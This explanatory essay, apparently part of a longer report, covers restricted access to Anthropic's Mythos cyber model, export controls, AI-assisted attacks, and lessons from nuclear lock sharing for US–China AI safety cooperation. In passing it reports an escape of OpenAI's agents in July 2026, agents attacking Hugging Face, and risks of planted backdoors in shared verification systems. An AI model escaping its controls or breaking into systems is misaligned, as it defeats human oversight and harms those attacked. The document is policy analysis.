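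China's exclusion had begun earlier. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* relays a *New York Times* report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and that Anthropic immediately refused. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon, and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary work. They were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on AI companies, to any new American restrictions. Anthropic does no business in China, so sanctions would hardly hurt it.

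The Chinese fear is understandable. People in China can install the patches that Glasswing produces for shared software, but they cannot use Mythos to search their own private code or see flaws that its users have found but not yet reported. They have to trust that Americans are using the model for repair, because private scans give them no way to check.

### Sharing the results and keeping the model

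In August 2026, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's benefits to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the most dangerous kind of access, because a user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has much less opportunity to do that.

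Businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plan can now use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos scan code they own. A person has to approve each patch. Security companies are also building Mythos into their own products, where it performs a fixed task in the background. The hypothetical hospital with its own booking system could benefit from this arrangement if it could pay. The method depends on customers really owning the code they submit, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software would still help an attacker.

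Direct access has also broadened. Since 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access for security professionals, and Glasswing members have moved to the one called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use the newest version of Mythos. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2. The price of the newest Mythos starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, with exceptions for some existing customers.

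OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes enrolling in it before applying to Anthropic's. The two companies can therefore decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this power as new in the industry. An applicant rejected by one company can try the other, but this does not help an organisation that neither company trusts, or one in a country that the US government has told both to exclude.

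### How long the defenders' lead lasts

A head start protects a defender only if it lasts longer than the repairs take. Suppose a foreign water company needs four months to search its code, write patches and install them, and attackers will have an equally good tool by month 7.

| Situation | Defender gets the tool | Repairs finished | Attackers get an equal tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export control | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Safe with a month to spare |
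| Control delays only the defender | Month 5 | Month 9 | Month 7 | Exposed for two months |
| Control also delays attackers | Month 5 | Month 9 | Month 9 | Repairs finished just in time |

If an export control delays this defender by three months, it must delay attackers by at least two months to avoid leaving the defender exposed, and by three to leave the defender as well off as before. Excluding attackers is therefore useful, but also excluding foreign defenders can cancel the benefit.

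Other American companies caught up quickly. On 26 June, 80 days after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the White House had asked it to limit access. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. The government evidently considered GPT-5.6 powerful enough to need similar treatment to Mythos, though this does not prove that it matched Mythos. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent.

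Anthropic's own cheaper models have also caught up. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent, but each company used its own set of tasks, so that score is weak evidence of which company is ahead.

There is less evidence that open-weight models have reached the same level. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report, but those were fairly simple. The German Marshall Fund considers it unlikely that Chinese models will soon match Mythos 5, although they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can. Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.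 Exclusion thus seems to have given a lead of months over the best open models, but a very short one over American competitors.

Most attackers may not need anything as good as Mythos. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. Some attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers exploited basic weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, and that AI mainly made them faster.

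Restricting Mythos could not have prevented attacks that relied on open models and old weaknesses. The illegal resellers also show that a company cannot fully control its accounts. But these attacks don't show that exclusion has failed altogether. If attackers had a tool like Mythos, they might be exploiting many previously unknown flaws. The British agency did not find this, though attackers may have had no reason to look for new flaws while easier targets remained.

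States have more reason to look for difficult flaws. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been retraining open models for intelligence work. British officials are also using AI for defence. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a pilot called Project DROMOS, which used advanced models to find hundreds of potential flaws in government code.

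Anthropic reported in May that defenders could already find large numbers of flaws without Mythos by using publicly available models, though not the most sophisticated flaws. In three weeks, business customers used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They patched flaws faster than open-source projects did, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

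Attackers can use public models too, which makes any delay between finding a flaw and repairing it more dangerous. If a flaw leaks early, defenders lose some of the time the 90-day rule is meant to give them. A patch for open-source software is free to everyone, including people who would never qualify for Mythos, but each user still has to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

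## Sharing safety technology with an adversary: nuclear locks and US–China AI research

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock for nuclear weapons. About thirty years later, it refused to help China with the same kind of lock. American and Chinese officials now face a similar choice about AI safety tools. Sharing them could protect both countries, but some would also strengthen a rival.

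### How a nuclear lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people it should stop, but the original worry was America's own allies. Around 1960, German and Turkish pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs, ready to take off. At one German airfield, inspectors found that the only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

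In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space where a firing part had to go, and others blocked an electrical circuit. They had only 1,000 possible combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would open the lock in under three hours. A later type takes a 12-digit code, which allows a trillion combinations, and disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

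A thief might also wire around the lock. Designers therefore moved PALs deep inside the weapon and built some so that any attempt to break in would ruin the weapon. By the late 1980s, experts believed that even someone with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code.

Other devices guard against accidents, such as a fire or a plane crash, that could send stray electricity to the detonators. They block current unless they receive very particular signals. If two independent devices each fail in one accident out of a thousand, both fail in one out of a million.

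### What the United States shared and what it kept

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the United States could share PALs with the Soviet Union. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Soviet locks also protected Americans. The Soviet Union already knew how to build the bombs, and a lock would not make them more powerful.

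In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this success with later cases. His explanation depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by working with someone and cannot easily write down. Soviet engineers who heard that a coded switch could block a firing circuit could design one themselves. Sharing a more complex device takes much more trust, because experts from both countries must work together, often for years, and may have to discuss real weapons in detail.

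By the 1990s, the best permissive action links (PALs) were so closely built into the weapon that explaining how the lock worked might also reveal how the warhead worked. When China asked for help with PALs early in that decade, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American designs.

The two countries did cooperate on other nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the U.S. weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as the leader, eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. Direct exchanges between the countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s, as American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

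Russia received much more help in the same decade. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together on protecting warheads and nuclear material. Ding considers this long contact part of the reason complex technology could move between the two countries.

Pakistan was a harder case. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, according to a 2007 report in the *New York Times*. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, among other things, but the United States did not hand over PALs. Pakistan also suspected that American technology inside its warheads might contain a hidden switch to turn them off.

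Sharing a simple idea avoids both problems. The giver doesn't have to reveal its designs, and the recipient doesn't have to trust a device that a rival built.

Scientific contact can also outlast official cooperation. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, but experts from both countries still met there for an unofficial dialogue in July 2026.

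### When a safer weapon is easier to use

Critics of this kind of sharing worry that a state with a safer arsenal will take more risks with it. The history of PALs gives this worry some support. The American armed forces long resisted the locks, and accepted them partly because locked weapons were easier to move around. In a crisis, commanders could keep control of the weapons while spreading them out to make them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture.

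Nuclear locks could also give a rival the freedom to keep its weapons closer to ready for use. In the early 2000s, for instance, outside experts thought Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, a crude but effective protection against an unauthorised launch. Good locks might have made Pakistan more willing to keep the weapons assembled.

Suppose a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by nine tenths. The total chance still falls unless the owner deploys more than ten times as many weapons, so the lock will usually reduce the risk of unauthorised use. But this calculation leaves out deliberate use, and a larger force that is ready to fire could make a war more likely or more destructive. Some of the race models discussed earlier include the same effect, in which a safer technology encourages bigger risks.

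A recipient may also be slow to use the technology it gets, as the United States was with its own invention. In 1974, 12 years after Kennedy's order, two NATO members fought each other, and the American defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A PAL is a separate part of a bomb and doesn't change its explosive power. RLHF changes the model itself and can also make it a better product, so a country that shared RLHF with a rival might also improve the rival's AI.

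Complexity is also less of a barrier to transferring AI methods. A complicated nuclear device was hard to transfer because people had to learn about it in person, whereas a complicated AI method can be shared through a paper and some code, as happened when DeepSeek adopted Constitutional AI. Large training runs do involve tacit knowledge, but Ding's distinction is a weaker guide for software because an AI method can be both sensitive and easy to copy.

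In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons and could decide what to share. Companies own most of the important AI safety tools, so an American president who wanted to share one with China would usually need a company's consent. No AI company can make as strong a claim about its safeguards as weapons experts made about PALs, because users who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

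The closest AI equivalent of a PAL may be protection for model weights against theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on technical standards for this while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as countries already do with encryption. The United States would benefit if the standards stopped terrorists or criminals from stealing a powerful Chinese model. American intelligence agencies might be less enthusiastic, because good Chinese security would also keep them out.

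Filters that remove weapons-related material from training data are another good candidate for sharing. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda mentioned at the start, describes careful filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. The idea is easy to explain and adds no general capability. Since anyone can download the leading Chinese models, better filtering in China would also protect people in the United States. The detailed list of what to remove would have to stay secret, like the warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear filter.

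### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate each risk for four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
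|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: they check claims about a system and do not improve it | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may reveal sensitive details | Minimal to moderate: a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can avoid sensitive subjects | Minimal: the work does not touch AI systems, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
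| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them too, but its partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: methods for drawing out a model's full ability add a little | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those methods | Moderate: tests of weapons knowledge or hacking draw on specialist secrets | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give the rival access to a model |

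These are the researchers' judgements, and no experiment lies behind them. The reasons are more useful than the labels.

Verification is well suited to sharing with an adversary because it checks a claim that a developer has already made. If a developer says that it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier checks whether that is true. Finding out what an unknown dataset contained would reveal much more. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle to military observation flights by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm how much computing power a training run used without seeing the code.

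In a real inspection, someone who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security systems. Some proposed devices avoid part of this problem because they work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor. A country that helps design a verification system could also sabotage it by leaving itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

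Protocols, which include companies' safety frameworks and common rules for reporting incidents, score even better, with a minimal rating for every risk. Partners can write them without giving each other access to a model. The main danger is political abuse. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of their own, and Chinese officials have relied on these rules to impose telecommunications standards that mostly came from Chinese organisations and favoured them. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as the exception.

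No rating in the table is higher than moderate, partly because Bucknall and colleagues chose kinds of work on which countries already cooperate or on which prominent groups have called for cooperation. They did not rate training methods such as RLHF, or flaw-finding models such as Mythos, which would probably score much worse.

They also did not investigate the benefits of cooperation, so the table cannot show which work is most worth doing. If cooperation on protocols had a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1, and cooperation on evaluations had a benefit of 10 and a harm of 3, evaluations would be riskier but much more valuable. Protocols may be safe to share partly because each side would learn little from them.

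Protocols may be worth more than this suggests. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. If so, getting every country to use what it already knows may do more good than discovering something new.

### Scientists who already work together

Researchers in the United States and China collaborate on AI more than researchers in any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and has stayed ahead. Most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author. The underlying figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they provide little evidence about the more hostile recent years.

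Anyone can read a published paper, so working with a Chinese co-author usually gives away little that publication would not. Co-authorship also gives scientists the personal contact that Ding considers important for harder transfers. That contact can also help capability research. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced the residual network, a design that greatly improved neural networks everywhere.

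The Singapore Consensus tests whether people from rival countries and companies can agree on what safety research to do. The first edition came from a conference in April 2025 and suggested that rivals could share some safety research, as aircraft makers do. A second conference, in May 2026, produced an updated version with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from Chinese and Western universities.

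The new edition goes further than the first, arguing that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn would often benefit everyone, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, a category that would probably include most training methods that also add capability.

Its argument is more convincing about preparing society for failures and misuse, a subject that the 2026 edition promotes to a main heading. This covers repairing software flaws faster, sharing reports of serious incidents, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. None of this requires a country to tell a rival how to train a better model. Both countries also have a strong reason to want the screening to work, because a virus made in one could spread to the other.

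### The incident channel

The two governments have been much slower than their scientists. They held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the governments of Presidents Trump and Xi announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments described the arrangement, but they left out most of the details. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would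 tell the other.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed why such a channel might be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. He describes several things that would have to be in place first:

1. Each government would need rules that make its large AI companies report serious incidents.
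2. The two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Each would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

Bucknall and colleagues classify incident standards like these as protocols, so the governments have begun with one of the less risky kinds of cooperation. They also announced the channel before agreeing on the definitions it depends on. If the United States counted only incidents that caused physical damage, and China counted any break-in by an AI agent, China could think the United States was hiding break-ins that it didn't count as incidents.

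A government that alerts its rival to an AI system's escape reveals a weakness, and perhaps a model it has not announced. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described more ambitious plans, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could stay close to a protocol if officials discussed only how to organise a test, but it would be riskier if they also shared techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. A week later, the governments' public statements still did not explain who would run the channel or what would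 happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump also mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave little explanation. As of early December, there was little public evidence that the channel was working or that the two countries had exchanged testing methods. The leaders may meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

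### What China asks for

Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* relays an account by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI, and should keep AI under human control at all times. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua for a similar version.

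China's foreign ministry had set out a wider position in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to create barriers. From this point of view, the safety talks among American companies and the refusal to let Chinese organisations use Mythos are examples of what the initiative opposes.

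China has an obvious interest in this position, since a country that is behind gains more from shared technology and gives up little by calling for openness in general terms. Xi's reported remarks also do not commit China to disclosing anything in particular about its own incidents. But Chinese support for safety work goes beyond speeches. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a research institute under the industry ministry. Another adviser to Chinese policymakers, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus alongside the head of the Frontier Model Forum.

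### The American case against sharing

In September, Trump argued against opening up American AI work to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the United States was at least a year ahead and that China wanted to stop American progress.

The argument for withholding safety tools is strong when they also add a lot of capability. If a shared training method saved Chinese developers two months, that would be a sixth of a 12-month lead but two fifths of a five-month lead, and five months is closer to the estimate that the head of the Frontier Model Forum gave Congress. If Trump has overestimated the lead, the case for withholding such a method is stronger than he suggests.

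Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. In his view, the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the current relationship allows. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

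Bessent made a different argument in an interview reported by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He said that Chinese models are responsible for any AI-based attack, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong as a general claim, since agents built with OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The second is more plausible, because a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws sooner. That is a reason to keep the best flaw-finding models away from a rival, but it does not apply to shared rules for securing weights or reporting accidents.

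Bessent himself accepts this kind of distinction. He told the same interviewer that keeping humans involved in major military operations has nothing to do with competition. Incident alerts are similar. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a warning would not help China build a better model, and without one China might mistake the accident for an attack.
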